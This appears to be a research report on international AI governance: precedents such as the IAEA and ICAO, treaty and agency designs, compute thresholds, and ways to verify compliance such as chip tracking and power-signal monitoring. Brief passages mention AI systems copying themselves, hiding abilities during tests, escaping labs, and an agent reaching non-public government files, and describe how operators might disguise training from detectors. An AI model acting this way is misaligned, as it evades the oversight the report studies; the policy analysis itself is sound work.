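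Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. Iran and North Korea have remained on the black list for years. American sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks, so the FATF could put little additional pressure on them.

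The FATF is also harder on weak countries than on strong ones. Its 2016 review of the United States found that the authorities often could not tell who owned American companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list. Banks can avoid Pakistan much more easily than they can avoid the United States.

ICAO sets standards for international aviation and audits the national regulators that apply them. In 2015 it published a serious safety warning about Thailand. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. Some proposals for AI, called jurisdictional certification, would similarly certify national regulators and restrict trade with countries that failed.

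Auditing regulators is cheap because ICAO examines 193 governments rather than every aircraft. But an audit can establish that a regulator has suitable laws and trained staff without showing that its decisions are right. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration was among the most respected regulators in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which was later grounded after two fatal crashes.

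Interpol passes information between national police forces, but its own staff cannot arrest anyone. Its "red notices" ask police to find a suspect and hold that person until a country can request extradition, and each country decides whether to act. Some governments have used these notices to pursue their critics abroad, although Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases. An AI agency with similar powers could warn countries about a dangerous model but could not force them to shut it down.

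### Which conditions AI shares

The IAEA and the OPCW do best when inspectors have something physical to count and a clear rule to apply. The IAEA's threshold for a "significant quantity" of plutonium is the same as it was 30 years ago, and the ban on sarin bombs is unambiguous. Inspectors could also count AI chips, but counting them does not show what people use them for. The rules for AI would be less clear, because compute thresholds soon go out of date and governments disagree about which models are dangerous.

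States must also face a penalty for refusing to cooperate. The Chemical Weapons Convention used trade restrictions, and the FATF works through banks. Most countries could be penalized in a similar way over AI, because they depend on the few companies that make the most advanced chips. Threatening to cut off that supply would have less effect on China, which makes its own chips, and hardly any on the United States.

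An AI inspection agency would need to work faster than arms control has. The IAEA board took 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach, and the United States took 26 years from the start of the Chemical Weapons Convention to destroy its stocks. Those delays were tolerable because building a nuclear arsenal is slow and old chemical shells mostly stay in storage. Leading AI companies may be only a few months apart, so an agency that worked at this pace would report on models that were already out of date.

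The most important condition is the support of the strongest states. Accascina, a former UN official, is encouraged by the IAEA's history. In 1953 two hostile powers dominated nuclear technology, as the United States and China now dominate AI, and an agreement looked impossible. He says both decided it was better to see what the other was doing, and the IAEA was working four years later. He suggests starting small, with a UN unit that tests models under voluntary agreements like those developers already have with Britain and the United States.

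His account leaves out that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to open its weapons programme to IAEA inspectors, so the agency did not reveal either programme to the other side. Its main job became stopping other countries from getting the bomb, which both powers wanted. An AI agency of that kind might keep dangerous models from smaller states while leaving alone the American and Chinese developers, whose haste it is supposed to restrain.

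The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for inspecting the leaders. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. No international police force backed them, but each country complied because it valued the other's compliance, and either could resume production if the other cheated. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. So two rivals can inspect each other effectively, but only while both want the agreement to survive.

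### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued at Chatham House, a London think tank, in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. McNamara (2024) reviews this debate in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* and finds some of the comparisons useful. He reports the objection that there is little hard evidence that AI could end human existence. A fault in an AI system that ran a power grid could be serious without being comparable to a nuclear war. People who accept this argument have less reason to create a body with powers as intrusive as the IAEA's.

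Harms far smaller than extinction can justify inspection. Governments let ICAO audit their aviation regulators, although even the worst plane crashes kill hundreds of people. The size of the possible harm affects how much power an agency should have, and the risk of a cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars could justify a good deal of it.

McNamara also points out that governments own nuclear weapons and keep them locked away, while private companies build AI. The experts who advised on nuclear arms control mostly worked for governments, but many AI experts have a financial interest in the industry they advise on. These differences make lobbying a greater danger, but private companies can still be inspected. The OPCW inspects private chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants.

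The hardest difference to overcome is that AI is easy to copy. Counting plutonium may reveal a theft, but counting can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was. IAEA inspectors can also return to a store they missed last year and still find the material, whereas nobody can recall published weights. A nuclear-style system could therefore help to control the chips and data centres that produce a powerful model, but it would be of little use once copies of the model had spread.

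McNamara suggests that governments could also borrow a strategy that Cold War rivals used to reduce tension, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction. One country takes a small, visible step and invites its rival to match it. Each matched step makes a larger one less risky. The United States might, for example, delay one training run and ask China to do the same. This would not require a new agency at first, but each side would need to know whether the other had delayed its run.

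## Designs proposed for an international AI agency

Researchers, politicians and company executives have proposed dozens of international bodies for AI, and LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new institutions. The designs range from bodies that would gather information and recommend standards to those that would let only one laboratory in the world build advanced AI. Proposals with the same name can involve different powers, so one "IAEA for AI" might only collect reports while another could shut down data centres.

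### Advice and a registry of incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containment, the barriers that stop a model under test from reaching outside computers. It would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually.

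A registry would help most when an accident crosses a border. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government website for health statistics, as Biometric Update reported. If developers had to report such incidents to an international body, it could warn other governments and laboratories about the same weakness. But developers have a reason to hide embarrassing accidents, and the scientists' proposal, as CNA describes it, includes no penalty for failing to report them.

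A registry also comes into use only after something has gone wrong. Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, argues that a sufficiently capable model creates a new threat before anyone misuses it. According to Biometric Update, he proposes instead that developers confidentially notify a regulator in advance, assess the risk and limit who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

Yann LeCun, who blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures, did not sign the scientists' letter. Even if he is right, containment standards could still be useful, since they are meant to prevent such failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, but control over the EU market does little to prevent accidents in a Californian laboratory.

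### Certifying national regulators

Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise their 2023 plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO) in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. A few states would found it, agree on minimum standards and let it check whether each member's laws met them. It would audit governments and leave them to regulate developers, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. A state could fail the audit if its rules were too weak or if it did not enforce them.

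Certified states would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states, and might also have to stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them. Suppose the safety rules would cost a country $2 billion a year, and its companies make a 10% profit on the AI goods they export. If they sell $10 billion of these goods to certified states, staying out costs the country $1 billion in profit, and it may prefer to do so. If they sell $30 billion, staying out costs $3 billion, and the country should join. The scheme therefore needs some large markets among its founders, but it becomes more attractive as other states join.

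The import ban may be hard to apply now that so many companies use AI to write software. A customs officer cannot tell whether an AI model wrote the code in a washing machine, or which country the model came from. A ban on exporting chips would be easier to define, because a chip is a physical product from one of a few manufacturers.

Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes from their scheme, because they expect it to need a different approach. This makes the scheme easier for governments to accept, but a government could exempt a favoured company's next model by calling it a defence project.

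Regroup Playbook's newsletter *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons because aviation, like AI, is part of daily life, and its rules have allowed the industry to grow. It cites a recent computer failure that grounded flights across the United States, during which more than 3,500 aircraft landed safely because controllers and pilots had standing procedures to follow. An AI agency could likewise require developers to rehearse how they would shut down a swarm of agents and whom they would call first.

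Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* recommends starting with a body that brings national safety authorities together. Each state would require developers to register their models, disclose information about them and set "tripwires", warning signs that require a response. Restrictions on market access could come later.

### Inspecting developers

In May 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released a model.

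The founders suggested reaching this point in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the practices the agency might later require, and individual countries would then write those practices into law. The founders wanted the agency to focus on threats to human existence and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. They also wanted to exempt smaller projects from this kind of regulation.

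They did not say which states would join or what would happen if a developer refused an inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) fills part of this gap by combining two institutions. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules for frontier AI and make them consistent. A separate agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop states without approved rules from importing advanced chips. If a government protected a company that broke the rules, the company could no longer import the chips it needed for its next model, though it would keep those it already had.

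### A treaty whose duties begin at a threshold

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would impose duties on a developer only once it trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute. The treaty would cover civilian and military AI, and they think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

1. National AI safety institutes set the threshold and revise it as technology improves.
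2. Companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are and report how much they use.
3. When a developer exceeds the threshold, a public institute tests the model at intervals during its development. The institute gets more access than an ordinary user, and may examine the model's internal workings.
4. Auditors, who could be private, check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk.
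5. If an institute decides that the risk is unacceptable, the government concerned must make the developer pause.

The treaty sets no penalty for a government that does not order the pause. It is also somewhat unclear about what happens when a test is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only when an institute determines that it does, and an institute could easily reach neither conclusion.

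Tests for dangerous abilities are likely to give inconclusive results. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that passes such a test is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model might answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He recommends tests realistic enough to persuade politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether novices get further with the model's help than without it. Such a trial would take time, and developers would want to know whether they could continue training while it ran.

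Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have written several treaty proposals, would put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to provide positive evidence that their models are safe, as companies do in other dangerous industries. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, has set a goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will suffer damage. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so a strict burden of proof might currently amount to a ban.

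The institutes Scholefield and colleagues propose would also have to trust one another. Secrecy may prevent an institute from thoroughly testing models built abroad, so China might have to accept American tests of American models, and vice versa. An institute whose country was ahead in AI would have a reason to be lenient. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out site inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave governments the power to stop development.

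### Banning the most powerful models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is a known way to do it safely. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban research that might make superintelligence possible with less compute. People could keep using existing models.

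Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips where inspectors could monitor them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use to someone evading the rules unless they could link it to many others. If a state still seemed to be building superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

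A similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's drafters call their numbers guesses and think a real treaty might leave them out, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements with the IAEA. They accept that governments might prefer to start with smaller steps that keep a later halt possible.

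The ban on research is more intrusive than the limit on training, because it restricts what scientists may study. The notes to Article IX of the draft cite an estimate by David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If so few people have the necessary skill, governments could keep track of them, but the number would matter less once AI could do most of the research. The drafters also suggest extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence.

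Supporters of a ban think it would serve every country's interests. Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers too. But governments would have to believe this, and many expect AI to bring them wealth and military power. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

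### One joint laboratory

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would jointly support a highly secure laboratory and share the benefits of its work. They would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI but allow systems built for narrow tasks. Miotti and Wasil proposed reserving training above 10²⁴ FLOP for the laboratory. The MAGIC paper deliberately leaves out how states would enforce the ban.

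A joint laboratory would remove the commercial race among frontier developers, because no rival could take its customers while it tested a model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that an international monopoly would also need less invasive monitoring than other restrictions, though it might erode national sovereignty. As with nuclear plants under the Baruch Plan, any large training run outside the laboratory would be illegal, so inspectors would not need to judge whether a run was safe.

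However, the laboratory's models might also escape or turn out to be dangerous, so Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let a joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP but forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that a joint project might also struggle to share its technology widely, because the same AI can have peaceful and dangerous uses. A model that designed medicines might also design poisons. If the project kept the model to itself and published only the medicines, poorer members would depend on its staff to choose which diseases to work on.

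### The powers in each design

| Design | Investigate accidents | Inspect developers | Order a stop | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' body (2026) | Collects incident reports | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| International AI Organization | None specified | Examines national regulators only | Leaves this to states | Withdraws certification, which leads to trade bans |
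| OpenAI founders' agency | None specified | Yes | Can restrict releases | None specified |
| Conditional treaty | None specified | National institutes and auditors, perhaps with international inspectors | Institutes decide and governments enforce | None specified |
| MIRI draft | Can follow up suspected violations | Yes, including data centres | The treaty itself bans large training runs | Member states impose sanctions or use force |
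| MAGIC | None specified | Leaves this to states | Members ban all rival projects | Leaves this to states |

Most of these designs predate the attack on Hugging Face, and none clearly gives the agency power to investigate an accident against the developer's wishes. An agency with a legal right to see the logs and publish its findings could do more than METR could at OpenAI, even without the power to stop a training run.

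### What should trigger the rules

Compute is the most common trigger, but proposals differ greatly on the amount. The last column of the table shows how long each training run would take on the machine from the earlier example, which performs a billion billion operations per second.

| Proposal or law | Threshold in FLOP | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | 17 minutes |
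| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | 28 hours |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 12 days |
| PauseAI, a campaign group, and the EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| California's law | 10²⁶ | 3 years |

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Miotti and Wasil's threshold would cover that model and many smaller ones, so their agency might have to supervise thousands of harmless projects. California's threshold excludes those projects, but it could also exclude a dangerous model whose developer had found a more efficient way to train it.

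States would have to keep lowering whatever compute threshold they chose. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 10²⁴ in just over two years. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold at least once a year. Other researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues suggest every couple of months. That would be very fast for a treaty body, which would probably have to let technical staff adjust the threshold without asking governments to ratify each change.

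A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely but could not apply before training began. Another option is to forbid particular behaviour. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and put them into operation by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. They did not say what the lines should be, but an earlier statement that many of them had signed listed several, including AI that copies itself without permission, launches cyberattacks on its own or hides its abilities during tests. However, a laboratory might discover such behaviour only when the model is already carrying out an attack.

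The rules could apply to companies instead of models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large frontier developers as organisations, partly because rules based on models and compute go out of date quickly. A company-based rule would cover a laboratory's security before the laboratory trained anything, which might have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But like Anthropic's draft bill, it could miss a small company that copied a powerful model.

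Company size may work better as a trigger in national law than in a treaty. American officials can demand an American company's accounts, but they could not easily check how much a Chinese company had spent if its government helped to hide it. Data centres are harder to hide, so under a treaty, compute could determine when international inspectors may visit, while each government could apply broader rules to its own companies.

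### After a refusal

Suppose a company called Delta, based in a member state, is allowed to use up to 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. Its electricity consumption suggests that it has already used three times that amount. It refuses to show anyone its records, and the training run will finish in a month.

Under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, the national regulator, not the IAIO, would deal with Delta directly. It could revoke Delta's licence and tell computing companies to stop serving it. If the regulator did nothing, the IAIO could withdraw the country's certificate, and other members would then restrict trade with the country in AI goods and chips. That would punish the whole country, but the decision would probably take more than a month, and Delta could finish its model on the chips it already had.

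Under the conditional treaty, the national institute could not test the model, so it could not be convinced that the model was safe. It could treat the refusal as an unacceptable risk and ask the government to halt the training. If the government declined, the treaty would set out no further steps. Other states could protest or impose sanctions under their own laws. They could also stop restraining their own developers, which would restart the race.

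Under MIRI's draft, exceeding the limit would itself be a violation, so nobody would need to prove that the model was dangerous. The agency would demand access to the data centre, and the government would have to shut down the training run. If the government refused, members could move from sanctions to sabotage or an attack. This is the only one of the three designs that might stop Delta within a month against its government's wishes, but also the only one in which a mistaken estimate of electricity use could lead to a war.

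In all three cases, Delta's government could end the dispute quickly by sending its own police to the data centre. The designs differ mainly in what happens if it refuses. If Delta were disobeying a government that wanted to comply, the mildest design would be enough, provided the regulator acted before the training finished.

### One agency or several

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no single global body could handle AI because it raised too many kinds of problem, involved too many kinds of organisation and divided the major powers too deeply. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no common authority.

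Four jobs have been proposed for international AI institutions: sharing scientific knowledge, agreeing on standards, spreading the benefits of AI and protecting international security. A body that spreads benefits needs poor countries as members and has a reason to make technology widely available, while one that keeps dangerous models out of the wrong hands has to restrict access. A single body doing both would face constant arguments about its purpose. Governments also approach regulation differently. Klein and Patrick describe the American approach to the internet as led by the market, the European one by rights and the Chinese one by the state.

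Events since then partly support their prediction. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. National institutes test models, and the EU enforces its own AI law. Biometric Update describes a similar division of labour, in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce rules and independent evaluators check compliance. It adds that nobody has settled who has the power to enforce what.

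Supporters of an agency can reply that it needn't cover all of AI. An agency that only inspected the largest training runs and investigated breakouts would not have to make decisions about copyright, unemployment or biased hiring software. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate. By this standard, the OpenAI founders' proposal is better than the one that cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and AI researcher Anka Reuel made in 2023. Marcus and Reuel wanted a neutral, non-profit agency in which governments, companies, academics and charities would work together on rules and technical solutions. Such a body could be a useful forum, but companies would help to run it, and its mandate to promote safe and peaceful AI would be very wide.

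The reply largely succeeds, because Klein and Patrick do not rule out specialised agencies and say that some functions may need entirely new institutions. Several institutions already govern nuclear technology, including the IAEA, an organisation for monitoring nuclear tests, and a group of states that coordinate their export rules. A narrow AI agency could likewise be one part of a regime complex.

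A narrow mandate would not prevent every conflict with other regulators. If the agency ordered a developer to disconnect a model that hospitals were using, a health regulator might order the developer to keep it running. A company could also report an accident to whichever body was likely to be most lenient. The agreement creating the agency would have to establish whose orders took priority in an emergency and require companies to send the same accident report to all the bodies concerned.

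States could instead negotiate a framework convention, a broad treaty to which they later add detailed agreements called protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, two legal researchers, recommend this because separate treaties on each AI problem could fragment the rules. States adopted the best-known example, the UN climate convention, in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005. Maas and Villalobos suggest listing the protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them. For AI, an inspection protocol would have to come first, or frontier developers could build several more generations of models before inspectors had any powers.

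## How an agency could detect violations

An inspection protocol would give an agency the right to visit developers, but its inspectors would need to know where to go and what to look for. An illegal training run doesn't leave radioactive traces, as nuclear work can, but it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and people to run it, all of which an agency could look for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, divides the problem into two checks. Organisations with large numbers of AI chips would declare what they own and what they use it for, and the agency would check that the declarations were true and that they were complete. A country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever check was easier to defeat, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres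 would achieve little if the country could hide another one.

| What the agency observes | What it can learn | How intrusive this is | Whether it works in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Slightly, since a few manufacturers hold most of the records | Partly |
| Data centres and their power use | Where large groups of chips are | Slightly from space, more with meters on site | Yes, for large sites that nobody is hiding |
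| Training runs | What the chips are doing | Very, since it needs devices or records inside the data centre | Only in small experiments and simulations |
| Finished models | Some of what a model can do | Very, since testers need access to the model | Partly, because tests can find dangers but not rule them out |
| People | Orders, intentions and hidden sites | Anywhere from voluntary reports to spying | Yes, but unreliably |

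### The size of a large training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The number of chips needed to reach the limit in that time is therefore

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run uses about 45 megawatts (MW), as much as nearly 40,000 American homes.

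A fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so the agency would have to keep lowering it and detect smaller and smaller violations. The table shows how small these violations would become if algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

| When the run takes place | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
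| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre.

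Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million, enough for about 30 of the 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once. Those million chips probably belong to many owners, so they are a rough upper limit on what one cheat could be hiding.

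Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is now. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A House committee has approved it, and senators have added a version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. An international agency would also need to track chips that stay in America.

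### Finding data centres

A data centre with 10,000 chips uses about 10 MW of power and has to remove the heat this produces. Its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on a fairly small building, so satellites can often find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

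Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records could confirm what satellites find, although factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. A 2023 study estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, few enough for an agency to visit them all.

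The run that needs 45 MW today would therefore be fairly easy to find, but in two years the same capability would need only 5 MW. A run could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 90 days with only about 320 chips and 0.45 MW. With a stricter limit, the agency would have to rely less on satellites and more on tracking chips.

Governments can also hide buildings on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 32,000 chips in the example fall within this range, so even today an agency could not be certain that a determined government was obeying a 10²⁶ limit.

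### Checking what the chips are doing

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and detailed scheme for monitoring training runs.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It also records a hash, a short code that it calculates from the copy. Anyone can check whether a file matches a hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash.
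2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each hash, and a secure procedure checks that its records are genuine.
5. Countries that make chips keep track of them, so that a developer cannot hide some from the inspectors.

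Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and 1,000 checks a year per inspector. With 20.2 million such chips, the agency would need about 470 inspectors. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP it would need fewer than 50, because a larger run uses more chips and a random check is more likely to find one of them.

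With these numbers, the agency has a 90% chance of finding a run within 30 days after it ends, which is too late to stop it. The agency could catch runs earlier by looking for smaller ones, but that takes more checks. The scheme is also reliable only for runs of at least twice the limit, because copies made before a run crosses the limit don't show a violation.

Many existing chips lack the security features the scheme needs. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would exempt some chips. He described his proposal as a set of open problems, not a finished system.

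Later researchers have tried to avoid relying on the developer's own chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, and trained software to flag anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in one test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

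If 32,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, the agency would receive about 3,600 an hour. It could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, as they probably would in a large training run, but the experiment didn't test this because it used a single chip and a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. The method also needs recordings that cover every kind of permitted work and contain no training. When Kimpson left out one kind of work, the alarm was on almost constantly, which an inspector would notice. When he let training into the recordings, the system could miss hidden training with no sign that anything was wrong.

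A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre and looked for this rhythm in five-minute recordings. They detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

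They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. A day of monitoring still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm a day across 1,000 data centres. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same training result. Nobody has yet repeated these tests in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

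A building's power use can suggest that someone is training a model, but not which model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and have a secure facility check the original data. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not prevent the training itself.

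An agreement might also try to slow AI development by limiting how companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing by purpose. In its example, research on making AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. Inspectors would still have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable and which as making it safer.

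### Inspection by sampling

An agency cannot examine every rack, the cabinet that holds a group of chips. If a fraction *q* of the racks break the rules and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 10% of racks are in violation, 30 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. That chance depends on the proportion of racks in violation and hardly at all on the total number of racks, so an agency could inspect a huge data centre with almost as few checks as a medium-sized one. Rare violations take far more checks to find. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company misreports 0.1% of its records, inspectors need 3,200 checks for the same 96% chance.

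The formula assumes that inspectors have a complete list of racks, choose from it at random and reach each one before anyone changes what it is doing. It also assumes that they recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half, 30 checks find a violation 79% of the time, and inspectors need about 62 checks to get back to 96%. Inspectors may also see violations where there are none. If they wrongly flag 1% of the racks that obey the rules, 30 checks of an honest company produce at least one false accusation 26% of the time.

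Random visits to data centres are much less effective than random checks of racks, because an illegal training run may occupy only one site. If one site in 1,000 is in violation, 30 random visits have a 3% chance of finding it. An agency would do better to visit all the largest sites regularly and choose only the smaller ones at random.

### Trade secrets and military sites

A developer's model weights may be its most valuable property, and a government may regard them as a military secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal verification scheme would prove that a country was following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

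An agency could have a sealed computer run an agreed test on a model and report only whether the model passed. A thousand such results contain 1,000 bits of information, whereas GPT-3's weights contain nearly 3 trillion, so inspectors could not steal a model this way. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects data while a program uses it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic. However, Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat current versions.

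Each side must also trust the equipment. China might suspect that an American chip contains a hidden flaw, and the United States would worry about the same thing in a Chinese one. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by splitting the light in the data centre's optical cables, so that each side can check the same signals on its own machines without having to trust a processor the other supplied.

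Military sites would be even harder to monitor. An agency might be able to count the chips delivered to a base and estimate its power use from outside, but few governments would let foreigners find out what the chips were computing. Exempting military sites would leave the same loophole as in Trager and colleagues' scheme. Disclosing where the sites are may be more realistic. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker.

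*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when the main difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban was how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets, who suspected spying, offered three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly begin with the largest data centres, but developers might then move their riskiest work to smaller ones, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

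### Small sites, later improvements and published models

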